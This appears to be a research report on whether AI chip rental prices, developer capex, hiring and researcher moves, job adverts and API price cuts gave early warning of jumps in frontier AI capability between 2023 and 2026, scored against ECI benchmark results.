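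Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the clearest case in which heavy spending failed to predict a jump in capability. Meta was one of the largest buyers of AI chips, but Maverick scored only four points more than Llama 3.1-405B had eight months earlier. The frontier score was 144.6 when Maverick was released and passed 147 ten days later. Meta released Maverick without reasoning training, which probably explains much of the gap. GPT-4.5, the best model without such training, was 7.0 points below the frontier, and Maverick was 4.6 points below GPT-4.5.

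Meta recruited heavily and raised its capex guidance from $66–72 billion for 2025 to $115–135 billion at the start of 2026. Its next large release, Muse Spark, scored 152.6 in April 2026, almost 20 points above Maverick. The frontier had risen by 14 points in that time, and Meta was still six points behind it. As with xAI, the increase in spending preceded a rapid recovery but not a new record.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 in pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much such an increase should help, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected. But it scored five points less than o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI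 believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a disaster.

Less than six months after GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 12 points higher with less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model and focused on scaling up post-training. Even if an outsider had known the size of both training runs in advance, a forecast based on size would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

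In 2025, Amazon opened an $11 billion site in Indiana for Anthropic, mostly using Amazon's own Trainium2 chips (S&P Global, 2025). Cleanview reports that the first 500 megawatts were ready in June 2025 and that the site passed one gigawatt in March 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and released Fable 5 in June, taking the lead for the first time since September 2024. This is the best match between a visible build-up and a new frontier model. But the dates don't establish that Anthropic trained the model there, and the capacity added in March probably came too late for most of the training.

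Anthropic had also taken the lead from a richer rival by mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic almost certainly had far less compute than OpenAI in 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most and xAI was probably fifth. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the best models, followed by Anthropic and then xAI. The order of capability still matched the order of compute fairly well, with Meta as the large exception.

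### What separates the hits from the misses

In the build-ups that preceded a clear improvement, the chips were running at least several months before the release, and the developer used them for a training method already known to work. xAI and Meta improved fastest when they could follow others into reasoning models. GPT-4.5 had the compute, but its training approach gave weaker returns, and Llama 4 Maverick seems to have had the same problem. Outsiders can use satellite images to check when the chips started running, but developers rarely reveal which methods get the compute until the model is out.

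A developer's build-up is therefore better evidence that it will catch up with the frontier than that AI capability will jump. For a safety team, a second or third company at the frontier can matter almost as much as a new capability record, because dangerous abilities then become harder to contain. But none of the build-ups in the table would have shown that progress would speed up in late 2024.

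Developers' own spending would be a more direct signal than hyperscaler capex, but it would give little warning. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and puts Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 at just under $10 billion, infrastructure included. When Epoch AI compares developers' research spending with their training runs, it assumes that a model comes out about one quarter after the spending. The model may therefore already be on sale by the time the company publishes its accounts for the quarter.

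## Rental prices for AI chips

A company's accounts may not show a surge in spending until after the model it paid for is released. Rental prices are more current because some indices update monthly and others hourly. Developers can also rent small clusters almost immediately, so a surge in demand for chips could raise prices shortly before a release.

### Contract lengths and sticky prices

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the rental market by the length of the contract:

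| Contract | Main customers | How the price behaves |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand and other rentals under 3 months | Customers who need chips briefly or in small numbers | Usually a fixed list price that the provider seldom changes |
| 3 months to 3 years | Smaller AI labs, companies with AI products, and overflow from larger buyers | Negotiated; the one-year price reacts most to a shortage |
| 4 to 5 years | Large AI labs, often renting 24,000 chips or more at once | Negotiated privately, well before the customer needs the capacity |

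This split limits what anyone can infer about frontier models from rental prices. The leading developers rent mostly on the longest contracts, and those prices are rarely public. These developers affect the one-year price only when they need extra chips or renew contracts on old ones that would otherwise return to the market.

A different problem with on-demand prices is that they stay flat for months and then jump, because a provider changes its price only if usage of its chips stays very low or very high. The cloud company Nebius, for example, listed Nvidia's B200 chip at $5.50 an hour in June 2026, according to Spheron (2026). By August it was charging $7.15 and had scheduled a rise to $8.50, according to Beam's *NVIDIA B200 Pricing*.

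The share of chips already rented can be more informative than the price. In SemiAnalysis's records, the on-demand price of an H100 was $2.20–3.00 an hour in every month from October 2025 to January 2026. Those prices gave no warning of the shortage in February, when on-demand H100s were sold out.

There is no long public record of sold-out capacity to compare with past jumps in AI capability. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı (2026) could confirm that chips were available for only 15% of B200 listings and 30% of H100 listings in early November 2026. But many of the other listings gave no stock status, so the true shares could be much higher.

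Amazon's list prices also adjust late. In June 2025 its cloud division, AWS, cut prices for several types of machine with Nvidia chips by up to 45%. *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (AWS, 2025) shows that the largest cut applied to machines with H100s. By then the one-year contract price of an H100 had fallen by about a third since late 2023. Frontier AI capability jumped two quarters after Amazon's cut, so a forecaster who read the cut as a sign of weak demand and slower progress would have been misled.

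Amazon later raised some prices. *Why Blackwell Didn’t Ease the H100 Market* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports a 15% increase for a machine with eight H200s, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour. The H100 machine, however, cost $55.04 an hour in both June and September 2026, although H100 prices elsewhere rose steeply in August. The June price comes from *Spotlight* (2026), a paper on training image generators, and the September price from *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on AI tools for scientists.

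### How SemiAnalysis and Ornn build their indices

Every month SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 companies that rent out chips, buy computing time or trade it. It publishes the range of prices between the 25th and 75th percentiles, then checks that range against actual transactions.

SemiAnalysis arranges some of those transactions itself by connecting AI labs with companies that have chips to rent. It also sells more detailed price data to institutional subscribers. This gives it unusually good access to private prices, but also a commercial interest in people considering the market important and hard to follow. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote that very few well-constructed rental indices existed apart from its own.

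The startup Ornn bases its price index on completed deals instead of a survey. The exchange operator ICE, which has announced futures contracts based on the index, calls it the first compute index built only from recorded transactions. Ornn has a commercial interest too, because it runs a marketplace for chip capacity (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Reported rental prices depend heavily on the index used. CF Benchmarks (2026), which launched a rival index in July, said that no single transparent reference price was widely established. In mid-October, the price of an H100 was $2.74 an hour in one index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

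Even SemiAnalysis's own measures can diverge. From October 2025 to March 2026, its H100 composite index stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 while the midpoint of the one-year range rose by 38%, so a forecaster following the composite would have missed the shortage. The composite combines survey results with prices collected from cloud companies and marketplaces, and it gives hyperscalers more weight, according to SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

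### The one-year price and the three jumps

The one-year H100 rental price is the best series to score because it goes back to 2023 and comes from the part of the market that reacts most to a shortage. The table uses the midpoints of SemiAnalysis's price ranges. A quarter's average is known only after the quarter ends, so each warning is dated to the following quarter.

| Period | Price per hour | Change | Warning in the next quarter? | Jump in the two quarters after that? |
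|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 2023 | $3.05 | – | – | – |
| H2 2023 | $2.98 | −2% | – | – |
| Q1 2024 | $2.80 | −6% | No | Yes |
| Q2 2024 | $2.35 | −16% | No | Yes |
| Q3 2024 | $2.30 | −2% | Yes | No |
| Q4 2024 | $2.00 | −13% | No | No |
| Q1 2025 | $1.95 | −3% | Yes | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | $1.95 | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| Q3 2025 | $1.78 | −9% | No | No |
| Q4 2025 | $1.72 | −4% | Yes | None by 13 August 2026 |
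| Q1 2026 | $2.07 | +20% | Yes | Open |

The monthly low was $1.70, in October 2025. The price reached $2.35 in March 2026 and $2.40 in April.

Two of the three warnings with a known outcome were correct. A warning would have been correct in four of the seven quarters that can be scored, and at that base rate, three random warnings would include at least two correct ones 63% of the time. The noise-to-signal ratio is 0.67. Only one of the three jumps had a warning, and that jump, in Q4 2025, is doubtful. If it is not counted, none of the warnings was correct.

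Even the two correct warnings are weak evidence. Both came when prices were still falling, but more slowly, which the common rule counts as faster growth. If the rule required an actual rise, this series would have given no warning before any of the jumps. Dating each warning one quarter earlier, assuming subscribers could see most of a quarter's prices during that quarter, does not help. Two of four warnings are then correct, against a base rate of 5 in 8.

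The long window can't test the signal at all. It has closed for only three quarters, and a jump followed every one of them.

Rental prices failed most clearly as a signal in late 2024. The price of renting an H100 fell by a third between the second half of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024, while OpenAI was preparing and releasing its first reasoning models. The price barely rose in Q4 2025, gaining less than three cents between October and December, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro.

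Almost nobody could have used this series to forecast the three jumps. SemiAnalysis had supplied rental prices to clients since 2023, but it made the one-year index public only in early 2026, after all three had happened.

The price of any one chip is also likely to fall as newer chips do the same work more cheaply, whatever happens in AI research. The H100 went on sale in 2022, so its price can fall even while demand for compute rises. For the same reason, a price rise is more striking for an ageing chip than for a new one.

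### Supply and demand in the 2026 shortage

The increase in early 2026 was far too large to be survey noise. The range for March ($2.00–2.70) lies entirely above the range for October ($1.45–1.95). When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s to rent, half the providers it asked were sold out. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September. Some companies that had rented whole clusters were subletting them in parts.

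SemiAnalysis ties the surge mainly to models already available to the public. It focuses mostly on coding agents, which write and test software over many steps, particularly Anthropic's Claude Code. It also mentions image and video generators and the Chinese open models GLM and Kimi K2.5. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) say in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that Anthropic would have grown even faster in February with more compute.

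Estimates of total usage fit this explanation. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number customers wanted. In Epoch AI's summary, supply is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold, although it warns that the two are hard to compare directly.

But supply problems also contributed. Memory prices had risen for several quarters and then soared in January, when contract prices for two common types were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. Some companies that rent out chips then delayed or abandoned new clusters because the higher purchase price would have reduced their returns. TSMC was also short of production capacity.

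Demand for AI chips must have grown faster than supply, because rental prices rose while the amount of compute in use was almost certainly increasing. Nvidia's data centre revenue grew by more than 20% in each of the quarters ending in January and April 2026, though some of that growth may reflect higher prices. A fall in supply alone would have raised prices but left customers using fewer chips. The memory shortage widened the gap between demand and supply.

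New chip generations can raise or lower rents. Most observers expected Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, to make H100s much cheaper, but when too few Blackwell chips were available, customers turned to older chips. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that this happened again in August 2026, when Ornn's H100 price rose by 22% in a month to $3.28. A delay to the next generation could therefore raise H100 prices even if no developer has made progress.

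### Whether the rise gave warning of the April models

The one-year H100 rental price rose by about a third between January and March 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at attacking software, and on 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5. A safety team that treated the price rise as a warning would have been on alert when both models came out.

Demand for chips to run a new model could plausibly raise rental prices before its release. A developer that expects a model to be popular needs chips to run it from the first day, so it might rent them some weeks earlier. Those chips don't have to arrive in time for training. SemiAnalysis also saw large AI labs renting on shorter contracts than usual to add capacity.

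This fits GPT-5.5 better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which should have required much less capacity than a public release. So the model for which a warning mattered most was the least likely to sharply increase demand for chips. Demand from existing customers could equally explain the AI labs' extra renting.

The rise also overlapped with OpenAI's run of frontier records from February to April, so part of the increase came after the first of those models. Neither quarter counts as a jump. At most, the price rise was one early warning of a narrow jump in cyber ability, and it gave no reason to expect that jump in cyber attacks rather than in software development or video.

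The case for inside knowledge would be much stronger if a developer with an unreleased model had rented far more chips than its existing customers needed. SemiAnalysis's published account contains no such example, so demand for products already on sale remains the better explanation.

### Tunguz's link between releases and prices

In late April, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) wrote that each big launch of the previous seven months or so had preceded or coincided with a jump in the B200's rental price. He used Ornn's index, which put the B200 at $4.95 an hour, up from $2.31 in early March.

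The claim could be true and still be useless for forecasting, because a price that jumps after a release, or at the same time, gives no advance warning of it.

Such a pattern could also easily appear by chance. Since GPT-4, a model has typically led the ECI for about seven weeks. If a price jump within four weeks after a new leader's release counts as a match, more than half of randomly timed price jumps would match. Including major releases that did not take the lead would raise that share further. Tunguz does not say how large a price change counts as a jump, how close it must be to a release, or how often prices jumped without a release.

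His account fits badly with the only ECI jump in the period he covers, which GPT-5.2 Pro produced in December 2025. That month falls within the six months of shrinking margins for cloud companies that he describes before the spring recovery. The extra cost of renting a B200 instead of the older H200 had also collapsed to $0.28 an hour by November as new supply arrived.

The size of the spring increase also depends on the starting date. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) put the rental price of Blackwell chips at $4.08 on 13 April, up 48% in 60 days, which implies about $2.76 in mid-February. If that figure comes from the same index, the price then fell by about 16% by early March, even though OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The rise to $4.95 is about 80% when measured from mid-February, compared with 114% from early March.

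The pattern could be tested on new data over the summer. After Tunguz made his claim, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which set a new record on the ECI. Yet Tunguz (2026) reported on 4 August, in *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox*, that B200 rental prices had stayed flat. Memory for AI chips had become 20% more expensive over the same period, so higher production costs had not immediately raised rental prices either.

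Tunguz's April forecast was more successful. He expected the B200 to settle above $5 over the summer, and by 7 September Ornn's price was $6.75. He based his forecast on a rule that short-term prices lead contract prices by about 90 days. The rule has a mixed record. According to the vendor's blog post on Blackwell, short-term H100 prices rose from $2.71 in November 2025 to $3.12 in January 2026, just before one-year contract prices began rising sharply. But one-year H100 contract prices were already rising in February, before the B200's steep rise began in March.

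### Autumn 2026

The steep rise in August and September is the next test of whether rental prices can warn of a capability jump. The newest models' ECI scores can't be compared directly with the older ones, so it isn't yet clear whether a jump followed. If one did, it would not change the earlier record much, but it would make the early warning before April look less like a coincidence.

H100s were still expensive in early November, when Sarı found a median list price of $3.92 on demand and $3.26 reserved. Phillips (2026) notes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that rents had risen over the year while prices for using models had fallen, so a forecaster cannot treat the two as one measure of demand.

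Then signs of spare capacity appeared. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rents for Blackwell chips by about 29% and that Anthropic was returning chips. US restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips may free up more capacity. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* described brokers' accounts of startups quietly trying to rent out spare servers.

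Falling rents would not be a reason for a safety team to relax, because they could mean either that customers want less AI or that new data centres have opened and researchers can afford more experiments. Rents fell throughout 2024, and the largest jump in AI capability on record came that autumn.

Prices agreed now for future chip use might distinguish planned needs from current demand. In April 2026 the data company Silicon Data launched a forward curve, which estimates the on-demand rental prices the market expects in later months. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that some companies were paying more than the current rate to secure chips in advance. If forward prices rose sharply while current rents stayed flat, buyers would be preparing for something other than current demand, but that could be a new product or an expected chip shortage rather than a better model.

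## Hiring at AI companies

A developer has to hire researchers before they can improve its models, so hiring could give earlier warning than rental prices. It might also show what the developer is trying to build. Four kinds of information about hiring are public:

| Signal | What outsiders can see | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Total headcount | Company statements, press reports and, since 2026, Anthropic's filings | Often months late, at irregular intervals |
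| Job adverts | The full text, on the company's own site | The same day, but companies delete old adverts |
| Moves by senior researchers | Researchers' own posts and press reports | Usually within days |
| Outside experts who write training data | A few adverts and occasional leaks | Unpredictable |

### Headcount

No official series covers staff numbers at AI developers. Epoch AI's *AI companies* collects them from company statements and press reports, and warns that they are not strictly comparable. For Google it counts only the main AI division, which leaves out many support staff of the kind it includes for OpenAI. The numbers also arrive late. When Epoch AI calculated revenue per employee in 2026, its latest staff counts for OpenAI and Anthropic were older than its revenue figures.

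| Developer | Period | Staff | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January to late 2023 | 85 to 300 | About 4× |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 to end of 2024 | 300 to 940 | About 3× |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 to September 2026 | 940 to 5,300 | 2.7× |
| OpenAI | February to late 2023 | 375 to 770 | About 2.5× |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 to March 2026 | 770 to 4,500 | 2.1× |
| OpenAI | March to December 2026 (plan) | 4,500 to 8,000 | 2.1× |

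The 2023 figures come from Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. Anthropic's later figures come from its registration filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Tetley (2026) gives OpenAI's later figures, citing the Financial Times.

Six intervals are too few for the common scoring rule, but hiring did not speed up before a jump in any of them. Both companies grew fastest in 2023, when frontier capability did not improve, and more slowly after progress accelerated. OpenAI's plan to nearly double its staff in 2026 is in line with its growth over the previous two years.

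OpenAI made the jumps of late 2024 without being the fastest-growing or the largest developer, which weakens the argument that the hiring of 2023 led to them, an argument that could also be made for the boom in chip sales. Anthropic grew faster than OpenAI in those years. Cohere, another developer, grew from 150 to 275 people in 2023 and has never led the ECI. Google DeepMind still had far more staff than either OpenAI or Anthropic in September 2025, according to Epoch AI (2025), yet an OpenAI model led the index at the end of all three jump quarters.

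Headcount seems to follow money more closely than it predicts capability. Pasricha found headcount growth in 2023 unsurprising given the billions that Anthropic and OpenAI had raised. Since then, revenue has grown much faster than staff. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $5 billion in seven months of 2025. In the year to September 2026, Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier.

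Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of research effort, because AI is doing more of the work. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an October 2026 estimate that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, was doubling roughly every month. By comparison, OpenAI's staff grows by about 6% a month at the pace in the table. The number of researchers therefore no longer tracks the amount of work they can attempt, although heavy use of agents doesn't guarantee useful research and a monthly doubling can't last long.

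Anthropic's spending has shifted in a similar way. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.80 on compute for every dollar it spent on staff. In the third quarter, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute, almost six times the $1.7 billion in staff costs reported by Kabir (2026) in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. Much of that compute serves customers. Still, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core plan as using AI to improve AI. If that plan works, the next jump in capability could come while hiring is flat.

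### Job adverts

Job adverts appear much sooner than headcount figures and contain far more detail. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) covers the roles open at four leading developers in early March 2026. Most of the growth was in sales and related jobs, which rose over a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. A rise in the total number of adverts would therefore mostly reflect demand for models already on the market.

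The text of a job advert can be more useful than the number of adverts. OpenAI advertised for a camera engineer to work on a battery-powered portable device, which points to a specific product. Anthropic advertised for people to build training environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises on, including realistic tasks with many steps. Those adverts suggest that Anthropic was working on getting models to do longer tasks autonomously. But models had been improving at such tasks for years, so the adverts gave little reason to expect progress faster than the existing trend.

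Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) ran into a similar limit in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*. ByteDance asks for skill with Nvidia's software in one advert and favours applicants who know Chinese chips in another, so it is evidently exploring both, but the adverts don't show how many of either it has. When a developer publishes little, it is useful to know even the direction of its work, but that doesn't show when a jump in capability will come or how large it will be.

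The nearest thing to a test is *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a blog post from around the turn of 2025–26 that used job adverts to forecast the next 6 to 12 months. It correctly predicted that Anthropic's revenue would surge, but its forecasts about research were much less accurate. It predicted major breakthroughs at Google DeepMind, where 36% of open roles were in research. OpenAI had only seven research adverts. The post considered that OpenAI might be fully staffed or hiring privately, but leaned towards the explanation that its research phase was over.

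OpenAI then set three frontier records between February and April 2026, while Google had set none by mid-August. A forecaster who ranked the companies by research adverts would therefore have got the order backwards. Three companies are a tiny sample, though, and breakthroughs at Google DeepMind may not show up in the ECI. Adverts may also miss the hiring of the best-known researchers, who probably rarely apply through a careers page.

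Counting adverts has practical problems too. The blog post put sales at about 40% of roles at both OpenAI and Anthropic, well above Denain and Hutcheson's figures a few months later, probably because the two sources sorted jobs differently. *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from the small job-alert service FirstIn, lists an OpenAI research role that had been open for 3.2 years in August 2026. Some adverts invite applications indefinitely, so when an advert first appeared matters more than whether it is still up.

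### Noam Brown's move to OpenAI

Senior researchers sometimes announce what they plan to work on, and Noam Brown did so unusually clearly. He had built an AI system that beat top poker players, then worked at Meta on one that played the negotiation game Diplomacy at human level. Imbue's interview *Noam Brown, FAIR* (February 2023) already discusses the benefits of spending more compute at inference time, which means letting a system calculate longer before it acts or answers.

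On 6 July 2023 Brown announced on Twitter that he had joined OpenAI. He wrote that he would investigate how to make his methods for reasoning in games "truly general", and that success might one day produce language models a thousand times better than GPT-4. Fourteen months later, on 12 September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which Brown had helped develop.

Under the common rule, this warning falls in Q3 2023. No jump followed in the next two quarters, but both jumps of late 2024 fall in the long window. The timing proves little, since a random warning would succeed in that window 7 times in 11. The content is much more impressive, because Brown described the general idea behind the largest advance on record more than a year before it happened, and no other signal so far has come close to that.

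Brown's idea was still a research goal, with no date and no evidence that the method would work. He had been interested in it at Meta too, and Meta released Llama 4 without reasoning training 21 months after he left. The change in July 2023 was that he joined the developer with the best model. A safety team could reasonably have started asking what would happen if the idea worked, but it had no grounds for going on alert.

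### Meta's recruitment in 2025

Meta's recruitment drive was much larger. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), which software compiled from press reports, lists 13 researchers as joining Meta from rival developers in June 2025 alone, including all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office. Shengjia Zhao, who also came from OpenAI, became chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence group a month later. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, nine to ten months after most of these moves.

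The table compares Meta's models with the frontier, using Epoch AI's scores. For each Meta model, the last column shows how long before its release another developer had first passed its score.

| Model | Released | ECI | Points behind the frontier | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | 11.6 | 7 |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 154.3 | 8.2 | 7 |

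By July 2026 Meta was as many months behind the frontier as before the hiring drive, although uncertainty in the scores could shift these lags by a month or two. Meta also raised its spending on data centres over the same period, so the scores can't show how much the new staff contributed. The drive was a fair sign that Meta would release a much better model, but a poor one that the frontier would jump.

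Some recruits didn't stay long. Kabir mentions one, with a reported package of more than $1 billion, who left in September 2026 after a year. By June, OpenAI had hired a researcher who had led Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

### How many moves led to nothing

Brown's move looks like a warning partly because o1 succeeded. A fair test would need every comparable move, including the forgotten ones. Keenable's list has 41 moves between frontier developers from January 2025 to August 2026, or about two a month, and 24 of them were to Meta. That period had one doubtful jump. A second list from the same tool, Keenable's *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* (2026), has 51 moves over almost the same period, so neither total is reliable. But both lists show that senior moves are far too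 common for each one to count as a warning.

The common rule can also credit a signal for the wrong reason. It would count the burst of moves to Meta in June and July 2025 as a correct warning, because the Q4 2025 jump came within two quarters. But OpenAI made that jump, after losing more researchers than any other developer on the second list.

New companies founded by well-known researchers are another comparison. Thinking Machines, started by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released two Inkling models in July 2026. The better one scored 150.2, about 12 points behind the frontier and level with GPT-5, released eleven months earlier. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had no model in Epoch AI's data by early August 2026.

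The 2026 moves are too recent to judge. In June, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). The long window for both moves runs from April to December 2027.

Neither Keenable list covers 2023 or records what the researchers said they would work on, so nobody can say how many others made promises like Brown's but did not deliver. A forecaster would do better to record such statements as they appear, along with the method and a date by which it should show results.

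### Experts who write training data

Developers pay bankers, lawyers, doctors and programmers to write problems, model answers and marking schemes for training. Spending on this work could show which ability is coming, but this kind of hiring is the hardest to follow. Epoch AI's staff counts leave out part-time data contractors, and its company database covers developers but not data vendors. Epoch AI's *AI Companies Documentation* gives Scale AI and Mercor as examples of such vendors. xAI advertised 27 roles for human data work in March 2026, but Denain and Hutcheson found no dedicated labelling roles at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Other developers tend to outsource the work or recruit for it less visibly.

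Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. On 11 December OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scored 68% on the company's own test of the spreadsheet work junior bankers do, up from 59% for GPT-5.1.

The seven-week gap is suggestive, but it doesn't measure the lead time, because the bankers had started before the leak. OpenAI also didn't say whether it trained GPT-5.2 on their work. General ability rose by 3.7 ECI points between the two models, which might explain the whole gain in finance. To credit the bankers, a researcher would have to show that finance scores rose more than scores in fields where OpenAI had hired nobody.

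Hiring is harder to interpret when it concerns dangerous abilities, because developers hire the same kinds of expert to test models as they might hire to teach them. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) describes Anthropic's adverts for specialists in particular harms, with salaries in the mid to upper $200,000s. A company spokesperson said such experts stress-test models and strengthen defences before release. A cluster of these adverts might mean that Anthropic expected a dangerous ability soon, or only that it was preparing early. Hiring bankers to build spreadsheets for a model is much easier to interpret.

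### A dataset that could test job adverts

Neither of Epoch AI's two studies compares job adverts with later model scores. Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of OpenAI's and Anthropic's adverts, which could be used for such a comparison. A proper test would also need adverts from developers that fell behind, such as Meta, and copies of careers pages going back to at least 2022.

The dataset would need each advert's full text and the dates when it first appeared and disappeared. People who don't know the later test results should then sort the adverts by the ability they point to, such as finance, biology or attacking software, and separate jobs training a model from jobs testing it. Contract work through data vendors would need its own category, with the client marked as unknown where the advert doesn't name one.

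The test would be to predict each developer's score in that subject relative to its own general improvement. Scores by subject would also give many more cases than the three jumps. Four developers, each with one major release a quarter and scored in six subjects, would give 96 comparisons a year. These would be far from independent, since a better model usually improves in most subjects at once. But a few years of them could show whether job adverts in a field come before unusual gains in it, and by how many months.

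## Price cuts for using AI models

A developer about to release a much better model has a reason to cut the price of its current one, because customers will soon stop paying for it. API price changes are public the same day, so such a cut would be an unusually fast warning. But most reports that AI is getting cheaper do not describe a price cut.

### What "the price of AI" can mean

A price cut can mean a drop in a model's posted price per million tokens, in the lowest price at which any model reaches a given level of ability, or in the cost of completing a task, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses.

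Suppose that in January only one model scores 80% on a test. It costs $10 per million tokens and uses 10,000 tokens per question. In June a rival releases a model with the same score for $1 per million tokens, but the new model reasons for longer and uses 50,000 tokens per question.

| | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price of the older model | $10 | $10 | 0% |
| Lowest price per million tokens for a score of 80% | $10 | $1 | −90% |
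| Lowest cost per question for a score of 80% | $0.10 | $0.05 | −50% |

Someone could truthfully report that AI had become 90% cheaper in this example, even though nobody cut a price. The real market works similarly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found only one case of a developer changing the price of an existing proprietary model. Developers usually keep the old model's price the same and release a cheaper model alongside it.

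Posted prices and task costs can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens, while in December GPT-5.2 used only about 5 million. The total cost fell to roughly a third, which means each token cost nearly three times as much.

### Zhu's price index

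*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how prices change when capability stays the same. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices from February 2024 to August 2026, mostly from archived web pages, covering 3,208 models from 86 providers. Zhu also estimated the capability of 782 models from 4,605 benchmark scores, using a method similar to the ECI's. The data include both a price and a capability estimate for 500 models.

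The index comes from an equation that explains each model's price by its capability and the month:

log(price) = a + β × capability + month effect + error

Here β is the extra amount that developers charge for a more capable model. The month effect captures how prices change from month to month for a model of constant capability. Zhu estimates the equation over 13 months at a time, because β has fallen over the years. The change in the index then splits into two parts:

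change in index = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

From January 2025 to July 2026 the average log price rose by 0.07 a year, and the growth in capability was worth 0.58 a year. The index therefore fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40%. All of the fall came from better models at similar prices. An index that tracks the price of each unchanged model fell by only 0.07 a year, or 7%.

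The 95% interval for the annual fall runs from 10% to 59%. The estimate depends on how Zhu handles errors in the capability scores and on the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Six of the ten linking benchmarks behave differently for models from different years, as they would if newer models had seen the questions during training. The table shows the annual fall in logs with and without those six.

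| How Zhu treats errors in the capability scores | All ten linking benchmarks | Without the six suspect ones |
|---|---|---|
| Draws many plausible scores for each model (the method chosen in advance) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Moves uncertain scores towards those of similar models | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Takes the scores as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

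Prices probably fell at constant ability, but two of the six intervals include zero. Zhu does not know which treatment is correct. Removing the suspect benchmarks barely changes the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998), but it does change the distances between them, and the price index depends on those distances. The 5-point rule for capability jumps also depends on distances, so suspect benchmarks could distort it similarly.

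Zhu's figures are list prices, so if private discounts grew over time, the prices people really paid fell faster than the index.

### When the index fell

The index fell in steps. February and September 2025 together account for half of the total fall, and May 2025 for another 14%. In all three months, models already on sale contributed almost nothing to the fall. The release dates below come from Epoch AI.

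| Month | Change in index (logs) | Main new models | Released | Previous frontier record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | −0.15 | DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini | 20 and 31 January | o1, 34 and 45 days earlier |
| May 2025 | −0.10 | GPT-4.1 nano and mini | 14 April | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 days earlier |
| September 2025 | −0.23 | GPT-5 nano and mini | 7 August | GPT-5, the same day |

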